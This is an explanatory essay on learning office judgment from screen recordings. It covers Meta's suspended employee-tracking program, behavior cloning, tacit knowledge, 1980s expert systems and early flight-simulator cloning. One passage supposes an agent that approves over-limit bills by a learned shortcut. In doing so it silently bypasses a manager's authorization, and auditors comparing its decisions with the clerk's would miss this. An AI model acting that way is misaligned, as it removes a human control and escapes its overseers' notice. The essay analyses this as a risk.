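# Can imitation learning from workplace screen activity capture the tacit judgment behind office work?

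## What would it mean to capture office judgment from a screen recording?

To train AI agents for office work, Meta recorded how its employees in the United States used their computers. It announced the program, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), to staff in April 2026 and suspended it two months later. Other AI companies are also building computer-use agents, which operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. One way to train these agents is with demonstrations, which are recordings of people carrying out tasks.

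Much office work is visible in a screen recording, but the judgment that directs it is harder to see, and experienced people often cannot put it into words. In the 1980s, engineers who tried to get expertise out of experts by interviewing them found the process so slow that they called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Recording experts at work seems to avoid the need for interviews, provided that a system that copies their actions also learns whatever made those actions good.

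### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta's tool logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on work-related apps and websites and took occasional snapshots of the screen, according to internal memos quoted in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Such a log is called screen telemetry. Meta's list included more than 200 apps and sites, and the logs may have held more than the company first described. One employee analyzed the log files using Anthropic's Claude and found code changes, web addresses, clipboard contents and the times when computers went to sleep and woke, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). Other employees replicated the analysis. Meta called the conclusions of the employee's post "fundamentally inaccurate" and declined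 to discuss its specific claims.

Meta's stated purpose for the tool was the modest one of improving its models at some basic computer tasks they did poorly. The memo announcing the tool gave choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts as examples. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, quoted a spokesperson who described the purpose similarly, and neither statement mentions judgment.

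Meta's leaders had larger hopes for their agents, however. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote to staff of a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. In leaked audio of a company meeting, described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's staff were on average considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data. Meta had not confirmed that the audio was authentic when Johnson (2026) wrote about it in *Zuck defends monitoring employees to win AI race in purported leaked audio*.

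If the audio is genuine, the comparison with contractors doesn't fit well with the talk of dropdown menus. Anyone can demonstrate a dropdown menu, so the demonstrator's intelligence matters only if the recordings also capture something about how intelligent people decide what to do. The employee who analyzed the logs drew that conclusion in her post. Meta had mentioned only the clicking, but she expected the data to yield "an AI that knows which dropdown to click, what to select" and what to do next.

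Protecting employees' privacy can conflict with capturing their judgment. Zuckerberg said in the same audio that Meta stripped out the content of the recordings as far as possible, and a spokesperson said that the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on what their screens contained. That is reassuring to employees who have personal documents open, such as medical bills. But which option a person should pick depends on what the document says, so the more thoroughly Meta removed the content, the less a model could learn from the remaining data beyond the mechanics of using a computer.

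Employees objected from the start. When one asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that nobody could do so on a company laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the program, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports. They worried about passwords, immigration papers and credit card details, and some worried about training their own replacements. In June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI laboratory, announced that staff could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions, though his memo gave no criteria for granting them, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. The pauses also weaken the training data, because the sensitive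 tasks they leave out often require discretion.

Then the data leaked inside the company. A Meta engineer reported that anyone at Meta could open databases holding what the tool had collected. The exposure covered about 45,000 tables, including private conversations and employee performance data, according to documents that WIRED saw. eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* reports that Meta discovered the problem on June 18 and dealt with it within four hours, but that the first fix did not hold. Meta internally rated the incident SEV 2, on a scale where SEV 0 is the most severe, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had looked at the data improperly, but it still halted the program. It told the press before its staff, which surprised some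 of them, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*.

Meta had not resumed the recording by mid-September 2026. It described the program as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it came back. Business Standard reported that the company has not explained how it used the recordings or disclosed whether it trained any model on them. The best-known attempt to learn office work from employees' screens has therefore produced no public result, and evidence about whether the method works has to come from elsewhere.

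Alexandr Wang, who now heads Meta's AI laboratory, said in a 2024 interview quoted by Platformer that no pool of valuable data for agents was "just sitting around anywhere". Other AI companies also want workplace data. OpenAI reportedly asked freelancers, through the contractor firm Handshake AI, to upload real spreadsheets and presentations from previous jobs. Johnson also mentions reports that Microsoft and xAI draw training data from their own staff.

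A finished spreadsheet shows the result of someone's work, while a recording of them making it also shows the order of the steps, the sources they consulted, and the figures they typed and then deleted. Oderinwale's essay *Automation's appetite for human traces* calls this kind of material procedural data and names two conditions for using it. First, the recording must capture enough context to make sense of the actions without capturing every stray keystroke. Second, whoever uses the data must be able to infer intent from it well enough to distinguish the judgment behind a decision from the action itself. Meta's tool is mostly relevant to the first condition, and whether anyone can meet the second is a harder question.

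### Behavior cloning

The most direct way to learn from a recording is behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict the action a person took from the recording of what they could see. It is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods in which a program learns from examples of behavior. Current agents also go through several other stages of training, but the basic idea is easiest to understand without them.

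Suppose a demonstration consists of a series of screens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, each followed by an action a₁, a₂, a₃, such as a click at a certain spot or a typed word. The model has a large number of adjustable settings, written together as θ. Given the screens so far, it assigns a probability to every action the person might take next. Training adjusts θ so as to

maximize Σₜ log p(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ ; θ)

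where the sum runs over every step t of every demonstration. (Practical systems usually supply the earlier actions and a written statement of the task as well.) If the model gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about −0.1 to the total. If it gave the action a probability of 0.01, the step adds about −4.6. A model can therefore score well only by expecting, step after step, what the person in fact did.

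This formula has no term for whether the action was right, why the person took it, or what happened afterwards. If the person made a mistake, training rewards the model for predicting that mistake.

Suppose a claims clerk checks the travel expenses of a company's staff. Company policy caps a hotel night at $200, and she receives a bill for $260. She phones a manager, who explains that the traveler had to stay near a client during a trade fair and tells her to pay. She clicks "Approve". The recording shows the bill, a few minutes without mouse movement, and the click. The phone call is hidden information, meaning something that influenced the worker's choice but is absent from the recording. A model might learn something from the idle minutes if the log includes times, but they would look much the same if the clerk had taken a break.

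Now suppose the recordings contain ten such bills that all look alike on the screen. After calling the manager, the clerk approved three and refused seven. A model that gives approval the probability p scores 3 log p + 7 log(1 − p) on these ten decisions. The score is highest where 3/p = 7/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.3. By the standard of behavior cloning, then, the best model approves 30 percent of over-limit bills at random. It reproduces the clerk's approval rate, but which bills it approves doesn't depend on the manager's answers.

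### Knowledge that people use and cannot state

The manager's answer is missing from the recording, but the clerk could have said at once why she approved the bill if anyone had asked. Tacit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and may be unable to state.

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognize a face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. The police can recover some of this knowledge by having a witness build a likeness from pictures of noses and mouths, but she still cannot say how she matches the pictures to her memory. Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person attends *from* many particulars *to* the whole they make up, and loses hold of the whole when she turns to the particulars, as a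 pianist stumbles when he thinks about his fingers. The clerk uses this kind of knowledge when a bill strikes her as wrong before she knows why. The total may be suspiciously round, or the hotel may be ten minutes from the traveler's own house. Asked afterwards, she will give a reason, which may be right. Oderinwale describes such explanations as lossy reconstructions of the judgment, which is a good reason not to treat an expert's own account as the correct answer.

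Polanyi also supplied what may be the best argument for recording people at work. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he observed that an apprentice who watches a master picks up the rules of the craft, including rules that the master does not know. If people can learn unspoken rules by watching, perhaps a model can too, despite the failure of the interviews. The analogy is weakened by the fact that a model trained on screen telemetry has only the telemetry, while an apprentice clerk sits in the same office, hears the phone call, can ask about it, and has colleagues who tell her when she has gone wrong.

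How much this matters depends on why the knowledge is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge on this basis in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not. They may want to keep it to themselves, assume that everybody already knows it, or not realize that it matters. In the clerk's office, it might be that one manager grants exceptions only by telephone because he dislikes leaving a written trail. Somebody could simply write this down, and a patient observer might work it out from enough recordings together with the phone log.

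Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. The standard example is Polanyi's bicycle. A formula relates the curve a cyclist must steer to the angle of lean and the speed, but knowing it doesn't help anyone ride. Collins thought philosophers had made too much of this, because the difficulty comes from the limits of human brains and bodies. On a small asteroid, where a bicycle would topple very slowly, a rider might have time to apply the formula, and a machine could apply it on Earth. In an office, a practiced clerk uses this kind of skill to tab through a claim form without looking at the keys, or to flick to the right line of a long menu. Clicks and mouse movements record it quite directly, and it is roughly what Meta said it wanted.

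Collective tacit knowledge, the kind Collins considered hardest, belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living in that group. Balancing on a bicycle takes only somatic knowledge, but riding through traffic also takes a sense of what other road users will tolerate, which varies from city to city. The clerk needs a similar sense of what counts as a reasonable hotel for a senior consultant at this company a month after a round of layoffs. No policy document settles this, and last year's answer may now be wrong. Collins argued in 2010 that nobody knew how to build a machine that could absorb such knowledge. Language models have since learned a surprising amount of social convention from text, so his claim now looks less secure. But what one accounts department considers excessive this spring is unlikely to be in any model's training text, and the recordings contain little evidence of it.

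In the hotel bill example, the manager's "yes" is simply hidden information. The clerk's decision to call about this bill instead of refusing it immediately is a better candidate for tacit knowledge. If the company logged calls, it would capture the manager's answer and the fact that the clerk called, but it would still have to work out what about the bill prompted her to call.

### Three tests

People who say that a model has "captured" an expert's judgment may mean quite different things by it, and they need different evidence for each:

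1. **Matching the expert's actions.** Shown the screens from recordings that it did not train on, does the model predict what the expert did?
2. **Choosing well in new cases.** When a case differs from the recorded ones in some way that matters, does the model make a good decision by the standards of the work?
3. **Recovering the expert's reasons.** Can the model identify what the decision rested on, and so tell what would have changed it?

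Behavior cloning trains a model to match recorded decisions, and because matching is easy to measure, success at it is the easiest to overrate. Suppose the clerk handles 1,000 hotel bills. She approves all 950 that are within the $200 limit. For the 50 over the limit, she makes phone calls, then approves 15 and refuses 35. A model that approves everything up to $200 and refuses the rest will agree with her in 985 cases, or 98.5 percent, but it will refuse all 15 of the exceptions she approved. Routine decisions make up most of the record, as they do most of office work, so the overall agreement rate is a poor measure of how the model handles the few decisions for which the company needed an experienced clerk.

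A model that agrees perfectly with the recorded decisions may still choose badly in new cases. While the limit is $200, "refuse bills over $200" and "refuse bills over the current limit" produce identical decisions, so comparing a model with the recordings can't show which rule it learned. If the company raises the limit to $250, a model that learned the first rule will wrongly refuse bills between $200 and $250. A model can also choose well without matching the staff. If a clerk overlooks a duplicate claim and the agent catches it, the agent has made the better decision, but its agreement score falls. Whether a company should care more about agreement or about the quality of decisions depends on what it wants the system to do. A system that fills in forms as the staff do can do much of its job by matching alone, while agents that "primarily do the work", in Bosworth's phrase, will constantly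 meet cases that nobody recorded.

An agent may also choose well for reasons other than the expert's. Suppose the manager usually grants an exception when the traveler was visiting a client, and the notes on those claims tend to name the client. A model could learn to approve over-limit bills whose notes mention a client. Its choices might be very accurate, even in new cities and for new employees, and pass any reasonable test. But the clerk approved the bill because someone with the authority to make an exception had made one.

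Whether the agent's shortcut matters depends on what the company wants. If the company cares only about paying the right bills, the shortcut is harmless and perhaps better, since it saves a phone call. If it wants a responsible person to answer for each exception, the agent has removed a control, even though the monthly totals barely change. An auditor who compared the agent's decisions with the clerk's would find nothing wrong unless they looked at bills that mention a client but that the manager refused, and in the recordings those look like any other refusal.

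## Why did 1980s knowledge engineers struggle to get expertise out of experts?

An agent that copies the claims clerk may approve the right bills for the wrong reasons. One remedy is to ask her for her reasons. AI researchers spent much of the 1970s and 1980s questioning doctors, geologists and engineers in this way to build expert systems, which are programs that draw conclusions in a narrow field by applying rules obtained from experts. Interviewing experts and encoding their answers became known as knowledge engineering.

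Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, did more than anyone to promote the approach. He held that a program's power came mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from its methods of inference. If so, how fast engineers could get knowledge out of people limited everything else, and he called knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck in artificial intelligence. In a 1977 passage that Doyle quotes in *Expert Systems Without Computers* (1984), Feigenbaum wrote that much of an expert's knowledge stays private because the expert can't share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." This resembles Polanyi's view, but Feigenbaum was more hopeful. He thought a second person could uncover the private knowledge through painstaking analysis, as long as the expert was working on many specific problems.

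### How MYCIN got its rules

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, diagnosed serious bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. In *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their 1984 account of the project, its builders describe first agreeing with the experts on which concepts mattered and how they were related. This step was the hardest, because the engineer knew far less medicine than the expert, and the vocabulary a specialist uses with a novice is probably too crude for solving difficult cases.

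After that they repeated the same steps. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer edited the rules and ran some old cases to check that nothing had broken. If something had, they discussed it and changed the rules again. Otherwise the expert tried new cases until the program made a mistake, which started the next round. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases had caused no trouble.

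In an example from the 1974 version, the user entered a rule by typing, in something close to English, that if an organism is a gram-negative rod (a rod-shaped bacterium that reacts in a certain way to a laboratory stain), is anaerobic, came from the blood, and seems to have entered the body through the gut, it is probably a *Bacteroides*. The program prompted the user to rate the certainty of this conclusion from 1 to 10, and the user typed 9. It then printed the rule back in its own format, with the stain and the shape as separate conditions, and requested approval.

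Most of that rule could come from a textbook, but the 9 is harder to supply. Some experts wanted to see similar rules before writing a new one, though MYCIN's builders had assumed they could write each rule without looking at the others. This was largely because they found it hard to put a number on a rule in isolation. They could more easily judge that one piece of evidence was stronger than a second and weaker than a third. Experts also sometimes had to know what effect a new rule would have, so they couldn't ignore how the program combined its rules, as the builders had assumed they could. The experts were therefore learning to build part of a program as well as reporting what they knew.

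The loop did produce a good program. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked specialists to judge treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists found 65 percent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, a higher rate than for any of the five Stanford faculty members in the comparison.

A rule can lead to good treatment and still omit the reason for it. Clancey discovered this when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule didn't include any of this. A doctor who knows the reason can judge whether to accept stained teeth when a child is gravely ill and other drugs have failed, while a program with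 only the rule has no basis for that judgment.

Clancey also asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed. Very often they couldn't, or their answers came so slowly and tentatively that he did not think they had consciously reasoned that way. He suggested that the intermediate steps are much the same from case to case, so experienced doctors no longer need to go through them. An interview can therefore produce a rule that, like a recorded click, shows the action without the reason for it.

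### XCON's growing rule base

The method's great commercial success was at Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold VAX computers. A typical VAX had about 90 components, and somebody had to check that each order was complete and its parts would work together. In 1978 John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University began working with Digital on a program to do this, called R1 and later XCON. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the program worked out which substitutions and additions an order needed and drew diagrams of the layout, and Digital's manufacturing organization used it regularly from January 1980.

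The first version of XCON had about 750 rules and kept making mistakes. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that Digital almost canceled the project three times, because the name "expert system" had led people to expect an expert straight away. Digital put more than 50 person-years into the program. By 1986 XCON had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders. It had processed 80,000 orders and saved an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*.

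The rules kept changing, though. Bobrow and colleagues wrote that the cost of maintaining them was high but well worth paying. A year later XCON had about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year, and Digital was developing a new rule language to make the changes easier.

Slow interviewing explains only part of this. Of the 2,500 or so rules that Digital had added by 1986, slightly under 40 percent made major refinements to the program's existing knowledge and about 10 percent made minor ones. Another 35 percent dealt with additional types of computer, and 15 percent extended the program to tasks such as laying out cables. So about half of the new rules corrected or completed the program's knowledge of its original task. The other half covered work outside that task, so even a perfect interview in 1978 would not have supplied them.

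### What experts leave out

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) contains the best-known evidence that people cannot report how they decide. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked shoppers which was the best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When they asked shoppers why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied it could have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behavior by thinking of a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

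A shopper choosing between identical stockings has no expertise to report, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a surgeon or a clerk. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they work, so Ericsson and Simon favored having them think aloud. Reports get worse after a delay, or when the question is about causes the person never attended to. Well-practiced steps are also hard to report because people do them automatically. On this account, the clerk could tell an interviewer that she was looking at the hotel's address, but perhaps not why she noticed it.

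In 1987, the psychologist Robert Hoffman recommended that knowledge engineers watch experts handle unusually tough cases, or familiar ones with some of the usual information missing, because experts handle routine cases too smoothly to reveal much of their reasoning. But a review of knowledge engineers' methods, *First generation expert systems* (1988), found that engineers were often inclined to overvalue textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solve problems.

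Surgeons provide a closer test than shoppers. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, all reputed to be outstanding teachers, while they taught a colonoscopy to junior residents. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards invited them to add anything they had missed. They then went over the videotapes with the surgeons and asked probing questions about their decisions, a method known as cognitive task analysis. From these interviews they listed 26 steps and 14 or 16 decision points (the paper gives both numbers), and checked how much of each list the surgeons had covered in their teaching.

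| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Surgeons got credit in the first column for mentioning what to do, and in the second only if they described how to do it. Even the most thorough of the three surgeons left out more than half of the decisions.

The researchers found the missing items by interviewing the same three surgeons, so at least one surgeon could put each item into words when asked the right question. A surgeon might skip some of the items, such as getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, because everybody knows them. The study is good evidence that experts' unprompted accounts have large gaps and that careful questions fill many of them. It doesn't measure how much the surgeons knew that no question would bring out, because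 the lists could only include what a surgeon had put into words.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) gives a better idea of how much questioning helps. It concerns the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers interviewed three surgeons whose teaching they had filmed, recruited three more for interviews, and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. While teaching, the first three had left out an average of 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. In the interviews they described an average of 44 percent of all the steps unprompted and 66 percent when prompted. Because the average surgeon missed a third of the steps even with prompting, there is good reason to interview several experts. The process is also slow, and Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their analysis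 of this one procedure took about 30 hours.

### Skill without rules

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued that better questions would not help, because experts do not work from rules. Beginners follow rules, they wrote, but an expert sees a situation as similar to others she has met, and the appropriate response comes to mind as she recognizes it. If an engineer presses her for rules, she falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner, and a program that runs on those rules will not perform as she does.

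The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second, and he more than held his own. The brothers also drew on the experience of Feigenbaum, who with Pamela McCorduck had described experts who supply a rule and then object that it isn't quite true if you have seen enough cases, until the knowledge threatens to become "ten thousand special cases".

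Kaplan's games are good evidence that a strong player doesn't need to work consciously through rules, though they tested only one player at one kind of game, and he may have followed rules he wasn't aware of. They also don't show that a program must think as an expert does. MYCIN chose treatments well using rules that doctors may never have consciously applied. The Dreyfuses' account gives more reason to doubt that interviews will recover how experts think than to doubt that a machine will make good decisions. It is even mildly encouraging for imitation learning, because a neural network trained on thousands of cases doesn't need anyone to state a rule.

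### Reasons that fit the case

Paul Compton arrived at a different explanation while maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system in Sydney that interpreted thyroid tests. In *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013), he recalls that its rule base had to double over four years to raise its accuracy from 96 to 99.7 percent.

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, concluded that experts justify their decisions and never report how they reached them. The justification varies with the context in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but causes problems when an engineer stores it as a general rule.

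The clerk might explain that she approved the $260 hotel bill because of a trade fair. That is a good answer for a colleague who expected her to refuse anything over $200, but as a general rule it would also justify a $900 suite in the same week. If asked about the suite, she would say it cost three times what everyone else had paid. Each answer is honest but leaves out part of her policy.

"Never" is a strong word for a conclusion based on maintaining one system, and it goes further than Ericsson and Simon's work on thinking aloud would support. But Compton and Jansen's remedy, ripple-down rules, doesn't depend on the claim being literally true. The expert reviews a real case and the program's conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, she gives the right one and names a feature that distinguishes this case from the earlier case behind the faulty rule. The program then attaches her correction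 to that rule as an exception. In the claims office, the first rule might be to refuse bills over the limit. An exception would approve them during a trade fair, and an exception to that exception would refuse them if colleagues paid much less. Neither exception applies to an over-limit bill from an ordinary week, so the program still refuses it.

This asks the expert to tell two concrete cases apart, which people do well. When the maintainers of GARVAN-ES1 rebuilt it in this form, they could add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. Working without a knowledge engineer, a trainee pathologist at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney later built a system called PEIRS, which grew to about 2,000 rules. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that the company that followed from PEIRS has its technology at more than 90 sites, and that a pathologist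 typically needs a minute or two to add a rule. Many of these figures come from the company, in which Compton owns a small share. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* argued that the effectiveness of such tools still had to be tested by experiment.

Laboratory work also suits the method unusually well, because a pathologist who disagrees with the program has usually noticed something in the test results, and the program has those same results. The claims clerk may find that her two cases differ only in what a manager told her on the phone, leaving no feature on the screen for her to pick.

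### Procedure in the office

All of these accounts place the expertise in one person's head. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, studied how people in an office get through a task together. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), she described accounting staff dealing with an overdue bill whose paperwork was incomplete. The official procedure was a simple sequence of order, receipt, invoice and payment. The staff had to piece together from partial records what the company had ordered, received and paid for, and decide what to do about the rest. The finished file would be orderly and look like the result of following the procedure. Suchman argued that the staff create this order through their work, not simply by following the procedure. Clancey's *A Tutorial on Situated Learning* (1995) described a more general theory that every human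 action adapts to its surroundings as it unfolds, because seeing and doing arise together.

Diana Forsythe, another anthropologist, studied the knowledge engineers. She spent years in AI laboratories from 1986 onwards, and in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) she reported that the engineers treated knowledge as a thing in an expert's head that they could extract, usually through interviews and often with a single expert. They seldom watched experts at work. Anthropologists expect people's accounts of what they do to differ from what they actually do, and to omit whatever everyone around them takes for granted. Forsythe found the same gaps when the engineers described their own jobs as building systems and left out the meetings, e-mail and conversations that took up much of their day.

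Close observation of a few workplaces can show that people improvise and rely on each other, but not how much of the work depends on it. The clerk hardly improvises when approving the 950 ordinary bills out of 1,000. Suchman's account fits the other 50 much better, and those are the bills a policy manual will cover least.

### Was extraction the main problem?

Some people in the field thought too much was blamed on the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts. Doyle pointed to a 1980 workshop where two "mystery" experts arrived with their expertise already thoroughly documented, and each team of knowledge engineers had a working prototype within a couple of days. He allowed that the two may have been unusually motivated, but doubted that they were unusually able to explain what they knew. Some expert systems were also lasting successes. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*,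 quotes an account from the drug company Eli Lilly, where an expert system reliably reached the same conclusions about fermentation data as a specialist named Phil. People at the plant called it "Phil in a box", and it saved him 40 hours a month.

However, a prototype is a long way from a finished system, as the 50 person-years spent on XCON show. Doyle was more worried about brittleness. An expert system might handle one case perfectly and fail on a slightly different one, and only the engineer who built it would have expected the failure. A human apprentice fills gaps in her instructions with common sense, which these programs lacked. Later researchers tried to make the failures less dangerous. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes work towards a program that would recognize a case beyond its competence and ask for help.

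Companies could also use relational databases, which store facts in tables and leave most of the reasoning to people or ordinary programs. Tom Gruber's *Knowledge Acquisition* attributes businesses' preference for databases to the ease of building and maintaining them, but still gives the acquisition bottleneck as the main reason expert systems did not become ubiquitous. Gruber wrote a doctoral thesis on the bottleneck, so this emphasis is unsurprising. Gaines reproduces a 1985 forecast that the AI market would exceed $4.2 billion by 1990, including $810 million for expert systems, but nothing close to that seems to have materialized. Some of the technology survived in ordinary business software as "business rules", which could easily enforce a $200 cap on hotel bills, but the large-scale transfer of human expertise to computers that had first excited industry did not happen.

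These explanations partly overlap. Much of maintenance is further extraction, because when a product or policy changes, somebody has to go back to the people who understand it. A system can also be brittle because no expert thought to mention a particular case. Still, half of the rules added to XCON extended it beyond its original task, and the MYCIN team spent much of its time, especially in the early years, rewriting the program so that it could use new kinds of knowledge. Faster interviews would have helped both projects, but each would still have taken a lot of work.

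### What recording changes

Behavior cloning removes the need for experts to describe anything. A surgeon who forgets to mention a step still performs it in front of the camera. Nobody has to turn her skill into rules or guess how certain each rule is on a scale of 1 to 10. The recording also shows the work as people do it, including some of the improvisation that Suchman found went into producing tidy files.

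Maintenance is easier with screen recordings because employees produce new ones simply by working, and these can reflect changes in policy. But somebody still has to remove the old recordings or mark them as out of date, or a model will keep learning the old policy from them. In a business like Digital's, where half the rules changed in a year, many of last year's demonstrations would be wrong.

Systems that learn from data are still brittle. Compton observed that they avoid the problems of elicitation but depend on having data that is appropriate and varied enough. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that IBM researchers ran into this when they compared ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses. Ripple-down rules and statistical methods trained on examples did about equally well on addresses from the same area as the training data, but the rules did much better on addresses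 from all over India, presumably because they reflected an understanding of what an address should be.

Screen recording is weakest where work depends on what people say or only consider. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in help system, which was designed to infer what they were doing from their actions on the machine. The film captured their conversation. The copier could detect only events such as a button press or an open cover, so it often could not detect that users had misunderstood its instructions. Screen telemetry records much more than the copier could, but it also misses a conversation across a desk.

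Some decisions don't show up even on film. One item on the colonoscopy list is to consider giving glucagon, a drug that relaxes the bowel. If the surgeon considers it and decides against it, the film shows no sign of the decision. The researchers knew to list it because they had asked. There is also no record when the clerk wonders about a bill and decides it isn't worth a phone call.

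## What happened when researchers first copied experts' recorded actions instead?

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, accepted that experts often can't explain their skills and proposed learning from what they do. A person who can't put her "know how" into words may still be able to "show how", terms that Urbančič takes from Michie in *Learning and understanding human skill* (2001). A computer would record her at work, and a learning program would search the recording for rules. Michie later named this behavioral cloning. He and two colleagues demonstrated it in 1990 on pole balancing, in which a person keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right.

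In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko (1997) gave two aims for copying experts' recorded actions. The first was a program that did the job reliably. The second was a set of rules clear enough to show what the expert was doing and why, so that less gifted operators could learn the skill.

### The flight-simulator experiment

In the best-known early experiment, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, including Michie, modified a flight simulator to log what a person did while flying (*Learning to Fly*, 1992). Three people each flew the same route 30 times. They took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, leveled out, turned right, turned left to head back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. Whenever a pilot changed a control, the simulator saved 20 values, including the plane's position, speed and angles. Sammut (1996) reports in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems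 using symbolic machine learning* that a flight could produce up to 1,000 of these events and that the full log held about 90,000.

Before any learning began, the researchers cut each flight into its seven stages, because they had told the pilots what the stages were and wanted to give the program the same advantage. They also kept the three pilots' data separate, since people fly differently. One pilot may hold a steady height with the throttle, while another keeps adjusting the nose.

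For each stage, the researchers ran a program that built four decision trees, or 28 per pilot. Each tree was a series of questions about the current values that ended in an action. One tree controlled the elevators (which tilt the nose), and the others controlled the rollers (which bank the plane), the thrust and the flaps. The researchers wrote the code that worked out which stage the plane had reached and switched to the right trees.

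One pilot's tree for the elevators during takeoff was very short:

- If the nose is more than 4° above the horizon, keep the stick level.
- If the nose is at 4° or less and the plane is standing still, keep the stick level.
- If the nose is at 4° or less and the plane is moving, pull the stick back hard.

In other words, once the plane is rolling, the autopilot pulls back until the nose comes up. The nose actually rose to about 11°, close to what the pilot usually reached, because the researchers had built a delay into the autopilot to mimic human reaction time. The tree contains nothing about leaving the ground or climbing to 2,000 feet.

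Separate trees could also work together. In the left turn, the tree for the rollers banked the plane, and the tree for the elevators pulled the nose up more sharply as the bank grew steeper. The trees were not directly linked, but the elevator tree used the bank angle as one of its inputs, so the plane made a coordinated turn.

A pilot reacts to what she saw a moment ago, so the researchers wanted to pair each action with the situation that prompted it. The log did not record which situation that was, and Sammut admitted that "there is no way of knowing". Reactions take at least a second and vary considerably, and a pilot often prepares her response before the event she is responding to. The researchers settled for a guess, pairing every action with the state of the plane a fixed time earlier.

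An office recording has the same gap, and it is probably wider. When the claims clerk refuses a hotel bill, she may be reacting to the total, the hotel's address, or a note she read two minutes ago in a window she has since closed. The recording contains all three but does not show which one mattered.

### Smoother than the pilots, but brittle

The autopilots flew more smoothly than the people they copied. The researchers called this the clean-up effect, and Michie had also seen it in pole balancing. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) reports the same effect in a simulated F-16 fighter, where an autopilot built from 72 cloned behaviors controlled the plane more tightly than the human pilot had.

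A person's log contains many slips, and corrections after moments of inattention. Because these follow no regular pattern, the learning program can prune the branches of the decision tree that fit only a few odd events. Psychologists had already found that simple formulas fitted to experts' decisions can outperform the experts.

However, the researchers also used the simulator to choose among the copies. They pruned each tree further and further until the autopilot could no longer fly the plane, and kept the smallest tree that still worked. The pilots' recorded actions don't contain this information about how well each copy flies.

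Pruning may also help less in an office. The clerk's few over-limit approvals look much like slips in the data, so a program that discards rare and irregular actions could remove her exceptions along with her mistakes.

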